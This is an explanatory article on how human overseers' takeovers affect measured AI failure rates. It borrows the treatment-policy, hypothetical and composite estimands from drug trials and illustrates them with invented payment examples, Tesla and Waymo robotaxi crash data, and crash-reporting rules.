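# Measuring AI failure rates when human overseers step in

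## What a failure rate means when a person can step in

An AI system's failure rate is the share of the tasks it takes on that end in failure. Buyers and regulators use this rate to judge whether a system is safe enough to use, and developers use it to tell whether a new version improves on the last. The rate is simple to calculate when the AI works alone, but often a person can step in. For example, a safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car under test, and a programmer reviews an AI agent's changes before they go live. An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools. The driver and the programmer are both overseers, people who watch or review the AI's work and can correct, stop or replace the AI. Correcting, stopping or replacing the AI during a task is called a takeover.

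An overseer can change an AI's recorded failure rate without changing the AI. Suppose two firms buy the same program for preparing payments, but only one has a clerk who reads every payment and fixes the wrong ones. That firm will record fewer wrong payments, and its managers may well conclude that the program is excellent. But if the clerk is nervous and redoes many correct payments, and the firm counts every redone payment as a program failure, the program will look worse there than at the firm where nobody checks. The two firms are counting different things, so more data will not settle which is right.

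Medical statisticians face the same difficulty in drug trials. A patient who gets worse during a trial may receive a second drug, known as rescue medication, and the measurement at the end of the trial then reflects both drugs. To deal with this, statisticians write down exactly which quantity they want to estimate before they choose a method of analysis.

### Estimands and intercurrent events

That written-down quantity is the estimand. The estimator is the method for calculating it from data, and the estimate is the resulting number. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) gives a mean difference of −0.7 between two groups in a study as an example of an estimate. For an AI system, the estimand might be the share of a firm's payments that would go wrong if nobody checked them. One possible estimator is to let a random sample of payments through unchecked, in a test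 account, and count the errors. If 7 in 1,000 go wrong, the estimate is 0.7%.

The distinction matters because an estimator can change the question being answered without anyone noticing. Kahan and colleagues describe an asthma trial of the drug dupilumab in which some patients needed rescue treatment. The trial report called the analysis "intention to treat", which usually means that researchers follow every patient to the end, whatever else the patient takes. But the analysts had treated all measurements after rescue as missing and used a statistical model to estimate what those patients' lung function would probably have been without rescue, so a reader who trusted the label would have misread the result.

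The rules that most drug trials now follow come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. It completed an addendum on estimands, known as E9(R1), in November 2019, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted it as non-binding guidance in *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). The guideline builds an estimand from a few attributes:

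- The treatment is what the patients receive, whether a single drug or a whole regimen.
- The population is the group of patients whom the question concerns.
- The variable is what researchers record for each patient, such as blood sugar after 26 weeks.
- The population-level summary turns those records into one figure, such as a difference between two averages.

An estimand also needs a rule for intercurrent events, which Kahan and colleagues count as a fifth attribute. These are events after the start of treatment that, in the FDA text's words, "affect either the interpretation or the existence of the measurements". Examples include rescue medication, stopping the drug early, and death. In the guideline's example, two patients start on the same drug and finish with the same measurement, but one took additional medication, so the two measurements carry different information about the drug.

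A takeover fits this definition closely. Two tasks may both end without harm, one because the AI did the work properly and the other because an overseer deleted a disastrous command seconds before it ran. The remaining attributes also have counterparts: the treatment is the AI system in a stated configuration, the population is the tasks, the variable is whether a task ends in harm, which counts here as a failure, and the summary is the share of tasks that fail. Unlike a drug estimand, which compares two treatments, a failure rate describes a single system. But the guideline extends its principles to trials with only one group of patients, so the framework can still be used.

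The guideline also distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data, which an engineer reading an incident log could easily confuse. Data are missing when somebody should have collected them but did not. An intercurrent event, such as a patient taking extra medication, is part of what happened, and the guideline warns against treating it as a defect to be avoided, since it happens in ordinary practice too. *Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials* (Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues, 2023) adds that which data count as missing depends on the estimand. If a clinic loses touch with a patient after rescue, the later measurements are missing for a researcher who wants the outcome with rescue included, but irrelevant to one who wants the outcome without rescue.

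E9(R1) offers five strategies for an intercurrent event. With rescue medication as the event, they come to this:

- Treatment policy: use the patient's final measurement, whether or not the patient took rescue medication.
- Hypothetical: use the measurement that the patient would have had in a stated scenario without rescue medication.
- Composite: treat the need for rescue medication as a bad outcome in its own right.
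- While on treatment: use only what researchers measured before the rescue.
- Principal stratum: study only the patients who would not need rescue, whichever treatment they received.

Kahan and colleagues apply all five strategies to one imaginary patient. The results differ, but each is correct for the question its strategy addresses. The patient scores 3 after one month, stops treatment, and scores 5 after two months. The treatment-policy value is 5, and the while-on-treatment value is 3. The composite value is 0, because the investigators chose 0 for anyone who stops. The hypothetical value is 9, which has to be estimated because nobody observed it. The principal-stratum strategy excludes the patient from the calculation.

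### What the choice did to a real result

*PIONEER 1* (Aroda, Rosenstock and colleagues, 2019), a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide in tablet form, shows the size of the effect in practice. It randomised 703 adults with type 2 diabetes to a daily dose of 3, 7 or 14 mg or to a placebo, for 26 weeks. The main outcome was the change in HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which tracks average blood sugar over the preceding months. The patients' HbA1c averaged 8.0% at the start. From week 8, patients whose fasting blood sugar stayed above a set limit could get rescue medication, and those who got it remained in the trial.

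The researchers reported two estimands. The treatment-policy estimand is the effect of starting on semaglutide rather than placebo, regardless of what happened next. The second, which they called the trial product estimand, uses the hypothetical strategy. It is the effect if every patient had stayed on the assigned tablets and none had taken rescue medication.

| Group | HbA1c difference from placebo, treatment policy | HbA1c difference from placebo, trial product | Patients who took rescue medication |
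|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | −0.6 points | −0.7 points | 7.4% |
| 7 mg | −0.9 points | −1.2 points | 2.3% |
| 14 mg | −1.1 points | −1.4 points | 1.1% |
| Placebo | – | – | 15.2% |

At the highest dose, the drug looks about a quarter more effective under the trial product estimand. This is in large part because patients on placebo needed rescue medication far more often (last row). Rescue medication works, so the placebo group did better than it would have on placebo alone. Aroda and colleagues give this as the likely reason HbA1c fell further on placebo under treatment policy. Fasting blood sugar on placebo fell by 3.2 mg/dL under treatment policy but rose by 4.0 mg/dL under the trial product estimand.

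The gap reflects more than the effect of rescue. The trial product estimand also removes the effect of patients who stopped taking their tablets, and the researchers used a different statistical model for each estimand. The drug lowered HbA1c more than placebo at every dose under both estimands, and Aroda and colleagues judged the two sets of results broadly consistent. But patients on 7 mg lost 0.9 kg more than those on placebo under the treatment policy estimand (P = 0.09) and 1.0 kg more under the trial product estimand (P = 0.01), so only the second difference is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, even though the two are nearly the same size.

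Keene and colleagues argued in 2023 that a treatment has no single "true" effect, because the effect depends on how the definition deals with events such as rescue. By that argument, neither of the two semaglutide estimates is the one real effect. In early 2026 Troxel and colleagues proposed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that journals print only treatment-policy results in the body of a paper and move the rest to the supplement. They objected that a hypothetical scenario did not occur, and that estimating it takes assumptions the data usually cannot confirm or refute. In *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands*, Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues (2026) replied that an outcome can be counterfactual and still matter to a patient who is deciding whether to take the drug. They also pointed out that treatment-policy results need unverifiable assumptions too once patients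 are lost to follow-up.

Three of the five people who signed that reply work for drug companies. One of the three works for Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide and paid for *PIONEER 1*, where the hypothetical estimand gave the more favorable figure. Their central point holds despite the conflict of interest. European regulators' diabetes guideline describes the hypothetical strategy for rescue medication, and a comparison in which one placebo patient in seven took other medication can't show what the tablet does by itself.

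### Three rates from the same 10,000 tasks

A notation helps in applying this to AI. Statisticians who study cause and effect describe each patient by potential outcomes, the results that would follow under each possible treatment, only one of which actually occurs. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the two *PIONEER 1* estimands this way, with one variable for each patient's assigned treatment and another for their use of rescue medication at each visit. The treatment-policy estimand leaves the rescue variable at whatever value it takes, while the hypothetical estimand sets it to zero at every visit in both groups.

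For an AI system with an overseer, each task has two potential outcomes:

- Y(no takeover) is 1 if the task would end in harm with no takeover, and 0 if it would not.
- Y(takeover) is 1 if the task would end in harm with a takeover, and 0 if it would not.

Let T be 1 when the overseer takes over and 0 otherwise. The observed outcome, Y, is Y(takeover) for tasks with T = 1 and Y(no takeover) for tasks with T = 0. A rescue is a takeover in a task where Y(no takeover) is 1 and Y(takeover) is 0. An unnecessary takeover is a takeover in a task where Y(no takeover) is 0.

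Using one variable per task is a simplification, because an overseer may have many chances to act in a single task, and may act well or clumsily. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), a paper on experiments on AI agents, gives each possible intervention point its own variable, 1 for intervention and 0 for none, because an early intervention can change what the agent does later and which further chances arise. One variable per task is still enough to define a failure rate.

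In an invented example, an AI system works through 10,000 tasks, and its overseer takes over in 300 of them. In 60 of those 300, the AI would have failed without the takeover. The overseer prevents 56 of these failures, but the other 4 tasks still end in harm. In the remaining 240, the AI would have finished without failure, but in 1 of them the takeover itself causes harm, as when a safety driver brakes for a shadow and the car behind hits theirs. Of the 9,700 tasks that the overseer leaves alone, 10 fail.

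| What happens | Tasks | Y(no takeover) | Y(takeover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover prevents a failure (rescue) | 56 | 1 | 0 |
| Takeover comes, harm follows anyway | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Unnecessary takeover, no harm | 239 | 0 | 0 |
| Unnecessary takeover causes harm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No takeover, harm | 10 | 1 | unknown |
| No takeover, no harm | 9,690 | 0 | unknown |

The ten failures without a takeover are missed failures if a takeover could have prevented them. The table doesn't show whether one could have, because nobody took over in those ten cases.

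The treatment-policy rate, the average of Y, is the share of tasks that end in harm with the overseer in place. Harm occurs in 4 + 1 + 10 = 15 tasks, so the rate is 0.15%.

The hypothetical rate is the share of tasks that would end in harm without takeovers, which is the average of Y(no takeover). It counts the 56 tasks the overseer rescued, the 4 where the rescue failed, and the 10 failures in tasks without a takeover, but not the 1 task where the overseer caused the harm. The total is 56 + 4 + 10 = 70 tasks, or 0.70%.

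The composite rate is the share of tasks with either harm or a takeover. Drury and colleagues define a composite outcome as the ordinary outcome if a given event does not occur and a fixed penalty if it does. In their example, from a trial on nasal polyps, a patient who needs surgery gets the worst possible score of 8. For a yes-or-no outcome like harm, the penalty is 1, so all 300 takeovers count. Adding the 10 failures without a takeover gives 310 tasks, or 3.10%.

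The largest of these figures is more than twenty times the smallest, although all of them come from the same AI on the same day's work. The hypothetical rate counts 55 more failures than the treatment-policy rate because the overseer prevented 56 failures and caused 1. The composite rate also counts the 240 unnecessary takeovers, so it can never be lower than either of the others. The hypothetical rate will normally be higher than the treatment-policy rate, but it would be lower if the overseer caused more failures than he prevented.

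A more anxious overseer, given the same tasks, might take over in 1,000 of them, including 68 of the 70 in which the AI would fail. If the overseer prevents all 68 failures and causes no harm, the treatment-policy rate falls to 0.02% (2 in 10,000) and the composite rate rises to just over 10% (1,002 in 10,000). The AI has not changed, but it looks seven times safer by the treatment-policy rate and three times worse by the composite rate. Only the hypothetical rate stays the same, at 0.70%, and that assumes the AI behaves the same way under both overseers.

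That stability makes the hypothetical rate attractive as a description of the AI itself, but no log contains the entries for Y(no takeover) in the first four rows of the table. An operator sees 300 takeovers, 5 of them followed by harm, and cannot directly tell the 60 from the 240. Someone has to reconstruct the missing entries, as Waymo has tried to do for its self-driving cars by simulation.

A hypothetical failure rate without takeovers also has to specify why no takeover happens. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) summarizes the hypothetical strategy as "Suppose intercurrent events did not happen." The ICH guideline warns that this is not specific enough, because "If the patient does not take additional medication" could mean either that no such medication was available or that this patient turned out not to need any.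 In the AI example, if there is no takeover because nobody is watching, 70 tasks fail. If there is no takeover because the AI never gave the overseer cause for one, the 60 tasks that would have failed without a takeover no longer go wrong, and only 10 tasks fail, which is 0.10%. The first reading is the useful one for judging an AI's own reliability, because the second assumes away most of the errors that the rate should capture.

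### Estimands in AI evaluation so far

In June 2024, Duke University statisticians Binette and Reiter proposed using the ICH framework for AI in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*. They complained that evaluators too often compute a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items, without stating the quantity it should estimate (the estimand). They showed that this can lead to picking the wrong model. In one simulation, they trained two simple models to predict Californian house prices. The better model's typical error was about $74,000 and the worse one's about $200,000. They then compared the models using a standard method, which tests each model on data held back from its own training set, and it favoured the worse model in 75.3% of the repetitions. The training samples lacked a few unusual districts, where the worse model's predictions were extremely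 inaccurate. Binette and Reiter conclude that this method of comparison did not suit the estimand, which covered every district in the state.

Their version of an estimand has four attributes. Scope, metric and aggregation correspond to the population, the variable and the summary. They call the fourth "data acquisition/handling", and it covers how evaluators obtain their data and handle missing or inconsistent labels. The paper mentions intercurrent events, with a footnote that quotes a definition and names rescue medication, but does not include them among the attributes.

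This substitution is sensible for benchmarks, since nobody steps in while a model answers test questions. It suits supervised work less well, because a human takeover is an event in the task rather than a flaw in data collection, and it would have happened even if nobody had been measuring anything.

Even so, one case in the paper resembles the overseer's problem. Binette had earlier helped evaluate a system that groups patent records by inventor. To estimate its accuracy, the evaluators had annotators work out the correct groups for a random sample of 400 inventors. To save effort, the annotators could start from the system's predictions and correct them. This biased the result in the system's favor, because any error an annotator missed stayed in the "correct" answer. According to Binette and Reiter, the evaluators had measured the distance between the system's predictions and a version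 in which people had fixed only the sufficiently obvious errors, rather than the system's true accuracy.

A firm that measures its AI's failures by counting its overseers' corrections is in the same position. In the running example, this count would include the 240 unnecessary takeovers and leave out the 10 missed failures, which are the ones that did damage without anyone stepping in.

Binette and Reiter conclude that the evaluators should have declared the quantity they actually measured as their estimand, instead of listing the bias as a caveat. This is right as a rule for honest labelling, and the quantity was still useful for improving the system. But it would be risky as a rule for planning, and it is in tension with the ICH guideline, which tells researchers to start with the question and not let the available data dictate the estimand. An operator with a log of harmful incidents can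 truthfully label the result a treatment-policy rate, but that label doesn't establish that the rate is the one a buyer or regulator wants to know.

Later work follows the original ICH framework more closely but still leaves out the human overseer. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, applies all five ICH attributes to AI agents that use tools and stored routines, and lists possible intercurrent events: the agent never looks for a routine, finds one but does not load it, loads it but ignores it, runs out of its computing budget, or has a technical breakdown. The list omits human takeover, which is reasonable for a review about tools. Huang's *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) makes the related point that a score belongs to a whole configuration, not to the language model alone. That configuration includes the model, its tools, prompts, stopping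 rule and budget, but no person who might step in.

The omission extends to record-keeping. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns trials of how AI access affects people's work, reviews existing reporting standards and finds that they give no guidance on documenting an AI's degree of autonomy or how people modified or accepted its outputs. Without such records, an evaluator cannot calculate even the composite rate, which requires only counts of takeovers and of harms that occurred without a takeover.

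## Counting only the harm that happens with the overseer in place

The treatment-policy rate is the simplest of the three to calculate. In the example of 10,000 tasks, an analyst divides the 15 that ended in harm by 10,000. The analyst doesn't have to work out which of the 300 takeovers were rescues, or guess what the AI would have done next. All three rates still depend on a definition of harm and on the harm being discovered, which can take months with a wrong payment.

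The rate also describes the service people receive. A supplier waiting for a payment wants the right amount and doesn't care whether the program or the clerk got it right.

Unlike the hypothetical rate, this rate includes harm that overseers cause. Electrek (2026), a news site on electric vehicles, describes a July 2025 crash involving one of Tesla's robotaxis, which are self-driving taxis. The onboard safety monitor asked for help because the car would not move forward. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. A stationary car can also be a hazard, but it would not have hit the fence. A measure of the AI alone would leave this crash out, even though to the fence's owner it is a failure of the service. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five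 crashes up to late November 2026 in which a remote operator was driving. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not go on by itself before the operator took over.

The drawback is that the rate measures the AI and its overseer together. A rate of 0.15% could come from the AI in the example, which would fail in 70 tasks out of 10,000 without takeovers, from a much better AI that fails in 15 with nobody watching, or from a much worse one with an excellent overseer. In the language of estimands, the treatment is the whole arrangement, such as "this program, with a clerk who reads every payment", so the rate doesn't carry over to a firm without the clerk.

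### The trial statisticians' argument

*A Perspective on the Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies* (Fleming, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) made a longer argument for the treatment-policy strategy the year before Troxel and colleagues asked medical journals to put treatment-policy results first. Three of its seven authors work at the FDA, which had adopted the ICH E9(R1) guideline.

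Their argument starts from randomisation. When patients are assigned to the drug at random, the two groups are alike at the outset, so any later difference must come from the drug or from luck. Rescue medication comes afterwards, and the patients who need it are not a random selection. If analysts discard the data collected after rescue, the patients who remain in the two groups may no longer be alike.

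Fleming and colleagues imagine a trial in which a quarter of the patients are frail but hard to identify in advance. The drug's only effect is to harm the frail patients, who soon stop taking it and keep getting worse. An analyst who counts only what happens while patients are on the drug will miss this harm, because the remaining patients are mostly vigorous while the control group still includes its frail members. They also cite EXSCEL, a real trial of the diabetes drug exenatide. Patients who stopped their assigned treatment had about 5 to 10 times as many major cardiovascular events over the next 30 days as patients who stayed on it.

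Like Troxel and colleagues, Fleming and colleagues object that the hypothetical strategy depends on assumptions nobody can test. They add that the imagined scenario is often of no use to anyone. In trials for a kidney disease called IgA nephropathy, some investigators have planned to drop patients from the analysis once they start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that regulators recently approved for the disease. Patients who start one may have a different prognosis from those who don't, and that difference may vary between the trial's two groups. Fleming and colleagues also see no clear reason why a doctor would want to know how a new drug performs in a world without SGLT2 inhibitors. They object to the principal-stratum strategy on similar grounds, since a doctor writing a prescription can't know which stratum the patient belongs to.

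The warning about discarding data applies fully to AI, because overseers tend to take over when the AI is struggling. In the running example, an analyst who drops all 300 tasks with a takeover gets 10 failures in 9,700 tasks, or 0.10%. That is lower than the treatment-policy rate and a seventh of the failure rate the AI would have had alone.

The rest of the argument applies less well to AI, because it relies on a control group whose patients can also get rescue medication. An AI failure rate usually has no such control group, and people instead compare it with the rate of another operator, whose overseers are different. Medicine has a similar problem when researchers take a control group from outside the trial. *External comparators and estimands* warns that differences in follow-up treatment can then bias the comparison considerably, and suggests considering alternatives to the treatment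 policy strategy, including the hypothetical strategy.

A developer can sometimes create a control group by randomly assigning tasks to the old and new versions of an AI, with the same overseers for both. The difference in harm shows whether this firm, with these overseers, should switch. But measuring it takes a lot of data. Suppose one version would fail without overseers in 70 tasks per 10,000 and the other in 140, and the overseers prevent 80% of the failures of each. Harm then occurs in 14 and 28 tasks per 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 0.05 threshold, the developer needs about 17,000 tasks per version, compared with about 3,300 if there were no overseers.

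Fleming and colleagues accept the hypothetical strategy in rare cases, such as a trial with sites in Ukraine, where researchers may reasonably ask what the treatment would do if there were no war. The war will end, and doctors will prescribe the drug in peacetime. Many AI overseers are temporary too. A company that employs safety monitors in its cars usually intends to remove them. That makes the hypothetical question relevant but no easier to answer, because takeovers depend heavily on what the AI does, whereas the war had nothing to do with which drug a patient received.

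Fleming and colleagues prefer to run the trial where the rescue treatment isn't routinely used. Many clinics don't offer liver transplants for alcoholic hepatitis, for example, so a trial there can measure survival without transplants directly. An AI system can similarly be run unsupervised where its failures do no damage, such as the payments program in a test account.

### Official rules that start from harm

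The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. The company must consider reporting a crash if the automated system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over.

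The reporting threshold for self-driving systems is low. A crash must be reported within five days if someone is killed or taken to hospital, an air bag goes off, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, or a vehicle is towed. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Crashes with less damage are still included if the automated car struck something or was the only vehicle involved.

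Under the 30-second window, a crash still counts if a safety driver grabs the wheel two seconds before impact, so a company can't shorten its list by having the software hand back control at the last moment. The while-on-treatment strategy would stop counting at the takeover. That is dangerous because the period just after a treatment stops can be especially bad, as the EXSCEL figures illustrate. A strict treatment-policy count would have no cut-off, whereas the order doesn't count a crash 40 seconds after a takeover.

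Federal crash data leave out takeovers that successfully prevent a crash. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, notes that every takeover in the crash reports on Tesla's robotaxis ended in a collision. Because those reports include only collisions, they provide no evidence about how often takeovers work. California's disengagement reports, by contrast, have listed takeovers during testing.

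The order exists to help NHTSA find defects, and a list of harms can be enough for that, even without a count of the crashes that overseers prevented. In May 2026, for example, the agency opened an inquiry into the self-driving company Avride after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the agency cited cars that changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to slow for stopped ones. By August Avride had recalled 223 vehicles to correct the software.

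The same list is a poor basis for a failure rate. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far they travel, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says the agency has not adjusted its counts for either. The list also misses dangerous behavior that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on the case records no crashes. The complaint came from a member of the public, who included three links to video footage.

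The European Union's AI Act also makes harm the test. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

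If an engineer stops an AI agent seconds before it shuts down a power station, none of these has happened.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published definitions in 2024 that distinguish an AI incident, an event in which an AI system leads to harm, from an AI hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The engineer's rescue would be a hazard. Tesla's early crashes in Austin counted as incidents. *Tesla Robotaxis Involved in Multiple Crashes in Austin Despite Safety Monitors* (2025), an entry in the OECD's tracker of news reports, cites property damage as "fulfilling the harm criteria". An operator that logged hazards as well as incidents would keep a record of its rescues, but it would have to judge which takeovers "could plausibly" have ended badly. It would not have to make that judgment if it counted only harm.

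### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

The main objection to the treatment-policy rate is that it leaves out any harm the overseers prevent. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin began with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor. The company reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). In *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, Grzelewski (2026) cites Electrek's estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles over roughly 800,000 paid miles, and puts the rate at nearly four times that of human drivers.

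Both numbers behind that estimate are uncertain. With only 14 crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, assuming crashes happen independently and at a constant rate. The AI also didn't cause all of the crashes. Among the 17 narratives that Tesla had made public by May 2026, Electrek found one in which a city bus sideswiped a robotaxi and another in which a pedicab clipped a robotaxi's mirror at a red light.

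The mileage is uncertain too. For the period to November 2025, Electrek read about 500,000 miles off a chart in Tesla's earnings report, while Fortune (2026) gave 700,000. The 800,000 figure covers only paid miles, but companies must also report crashes in empty cars. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, two early crashes happened while remote operators were driving cars with no passengers aboard.

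Electrek (2026) itself objected in March that the software's own record must be worse than the reports suggest, because every monitored car carried a supervisor with a finger on a kill switch who was "presumably preventing additional crashes". Tesla has not disclosed how often the supervisors stepped in.

It is reasonable to infer that the cars would crash more often without monitors, but the crash reports don't show how much more often. If the monitors prevented one crash for each one that happened, the same cars on the same roads would have crashed about every 29,000 miles without them. If they prevented nine for each one that happened, it would have been every 5,700 miles. The 14 reports are consistent with either rate. The inference also assumes that the monitors and remote operators prevented more crashes than they caused.

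If that assumption holds, the rate still sets a limit, because the same software on the same roads would do no better than one crash per 57,000 miles without its human monitors, give or take the statistical uncertainty. A bad record with monitors aboard is therefore a good reason to keep them, while a good record is much weaker evidence that they can be removed, since the monitors may be the reason for it.

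Tesla began removing the monitors from its cars on January 22, 2026, and by the end of September its driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles, according to the newsletter Motorhead. Motorhead counts 24 crashes involving driverless cars in NHTSA's data, the first in May, and 19 crashes with monitors aboard since July 2025. It gives no mileage for the monitored cars, so the table uses the earlier Austin estimate.

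| | Monitor aboard, Austin, to mid-January 2026 | No monitor, all cities, to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 14 | 24 |
| Miles | about 800,000 | nearly 2 million |
| Miles per crash | 57,000 | 83,000 |
| 95% confidence interval | 34,000 to 105,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

On these figures, the driverless cars crashed less often per mile, contrary to what the objection implies. The two intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the gap. Even a real gap would not show that the monitors had been useless, because the driverless cars probably ran newer software, they worked in several cities, and Tesla chose where to deploy them first. In March, as Electrek reported, Tesla had a single unsupervised car on the road at a time, in a small part of its Austin service area. Without random assignment, nobody can separate the effect of removing the monitors from the effects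 of the other differences.

The driverless figure of one crash per 83,000 miles is a treatment-policy rate for a new arrangement with remote overseers, so it isn't a hypothetical rate either. Remote operators can still take over the cars, and by Motorhead's count three of the five crashes with an operator driving came after January 22.

A count of harm also depends on how harm is defined. In July 2026 Tesla said that its cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" safety incident, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said that in any reported incidents other road users had hit stationary Tesla cars. Motorhead counted three driverless crashes a month from May to July. Tesla's claim and Motorhead's count could both be true, because NHTSA's order defines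 a crash, while Tesla decided for itself what counted as "notable".

Supporters of the treatment-policy rate have a good reply to the objection about hidden rescues. A passenger in Austin in 2025 who rode in a car with a monitor on board faced the crash rate with monitors, however uncertain that rate was. How the car would have behaved without a monitor did not affect the passenger's safety.

The reply is right as long as the monitors stay and work in the same way. If a company hires less experienced monitors, or has each of them watch several cars from an office, the old crash rate may no longer apply. *Defining Clinical Trial Estimands* gives a similar caution about drug trials, where the treatment-policy strategy doesn't account for differences between a trial and ordinary practice. The reply also doesn't help a company or regulator decide whether to take the monitors out, because the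 only crash record they have reflects the monitors' interventions.

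## Counting what the AI would have done without the overseer

A company that plans to remove the safety monitors from its cars needs a hypothetical rate, which is how often the cars would crash without monitors. If the 10,000 tasks in the running example are payments, 15 go wrong with a clerk checking them, and 70 would go wrong if the clerk never took over. A manager who saw only the 15 might move the clerk to other work and see wrong payments more than quadruple. A company that only wants to reduce checking also needs the hypothetical rate, because it shows that the clerk's checking reduces wrong payments by 55.

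Some drug statisticians make the same case. Keene, Wright and Fletcher (2025), in *Commentary on Fleming et al*, describe a patient who stops taking an ineffective drug and then does well on another. Under the treatment-policy strategy, the good outcome counts in the failed drug's favor. An AI likewise gets undeserved credit when its payments are scored after a clerk has corrected them.

The argument is strongest when the rescues will stop once the study is over. Morgan, White and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the Estimands Framework to Non‐Inferiority Trials*, call an intercurrent event "trial-specific" if it happens in the trial but would not happen in routine practice. For example, some cancer trials let control-group patients switch to the new drug when their disease progresses, even if doctors could not prescribe it at that stage outside the trial. They recommend the hypothetical strategy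 for trial-specific events, provided researchers can distinguish them from ordinary ones. In a road test, a safety driver's takeovers are trial-specific if the company intends to sell rides without a driver. The actions of remote operators who will stay on after the launch are not trial-specific, so the failure rate should reflect them.

The distinction can change a decision. Morgan and colleagues discuss non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. They note that a treatment may pass when patients can have rescue medication and fail when they can't. The same can happen with a software update. Suppose the two versions compared earlier are an old one, which fails in 14 tasks per 10,000 with overseers and 70 without, and a new one, which fails in 28 and 140. If the developer will accept up to 20 more failures per 10,000, the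 new version passes with overseers, where the increase is 14, but fails without them, where it is 70.

### What "without the overseer" can mean

To define a hypothetical failure rate, researchers have to specify why the overseer doesn't take over. *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* points out that the outcome may differ between hypothetical settings. For example, *Handling rescue therapy in myasthenia gravis clinical trials*, on a disease that weakens the muscles, distinguishes a scenario in which rescue therapy is unavailable from one in which it is available but some patients don't take it.

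The AI case has at least four versions. The figures below are invented, and they extend the example of 10,000 payments.

| Scenario | Tasks that fail | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk has gone, and nobody answers the AI's questions | 90 | 0.90% |
| The clerk is at the desk and answers questions, but may not take over | 70 | 0.70% |
| The clerk may act only at an end-of-day check | 30 | 0.30% |
| The clerk skips the first takeover in each task but may make later ones | 25 | 0.25% |

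The familiar figure of 70 failures is in the second row. It is based on the 9,700 tasks without a takeover, all of which the AI did with the clerk present. Using it as the number of failures without a clerk assumes that the clerk's presence makes no difference. But the AI may sometimes ask the clerk which of two suppliers with the same name sent an invoice. If it would have guessed wrongly in 20 tasks without the clerk's answer, 90 tasks would fail without the clerk.

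In the third row, the end-of-day check stops 40 of the 70 bad payments before the bank sends the money. In the last row, the clerk gets another chance and catches 45 of the 60 errors at a later step. The other 15 go through, along with the 10 that the clerk never noticed. Both rows assume that the late corrections cause no new harm.

The first row applies to a firm that intends to dismiss the clerk, and the third to a firm moving to a daily check. The last row helps in judging a single takeover, for instance when deciding whether to keep the alarm that prompted it, but it would be far too optimistic as a forecast of unsupervised work.

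A firm may also want to change how often people step in. *tteICE* (2026) describes software for analysing clinical trials. Its hypothetical strategy can either remove the intercurrent event completely or set the event's hazard, the rate at which it occurs over time, to the level in the control group. An employer replacing experienced clerks with new recruits could likewise ask how many payments would go wrong if people took over only as often as recruits do.

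### Waymo's simulations of 2019

The best-documented attempt to calculate a hypothetical rate comes from Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service. In 2019 its cars drove 6.1 million miles in part of the Phoenix area with a trained operator in the driver's seat. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), all from Waymo, list every contact between these cars and another object, however slight. They note that a result with an operator aboard may differ from what the car would have done alone, so they also simulated what would have happened if the operator had not disengaged (switched off) the automated driving.

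Waymo's engineers start the simulation by giving the driving software the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration at the moment of disengagement, along with what its sensors recorded. They then calculate how the car would have moved. They use the software version that was running in the car that day. A newer version would have made the results look better than they should, because Waymo had used the 2019 disengagements to improve it.

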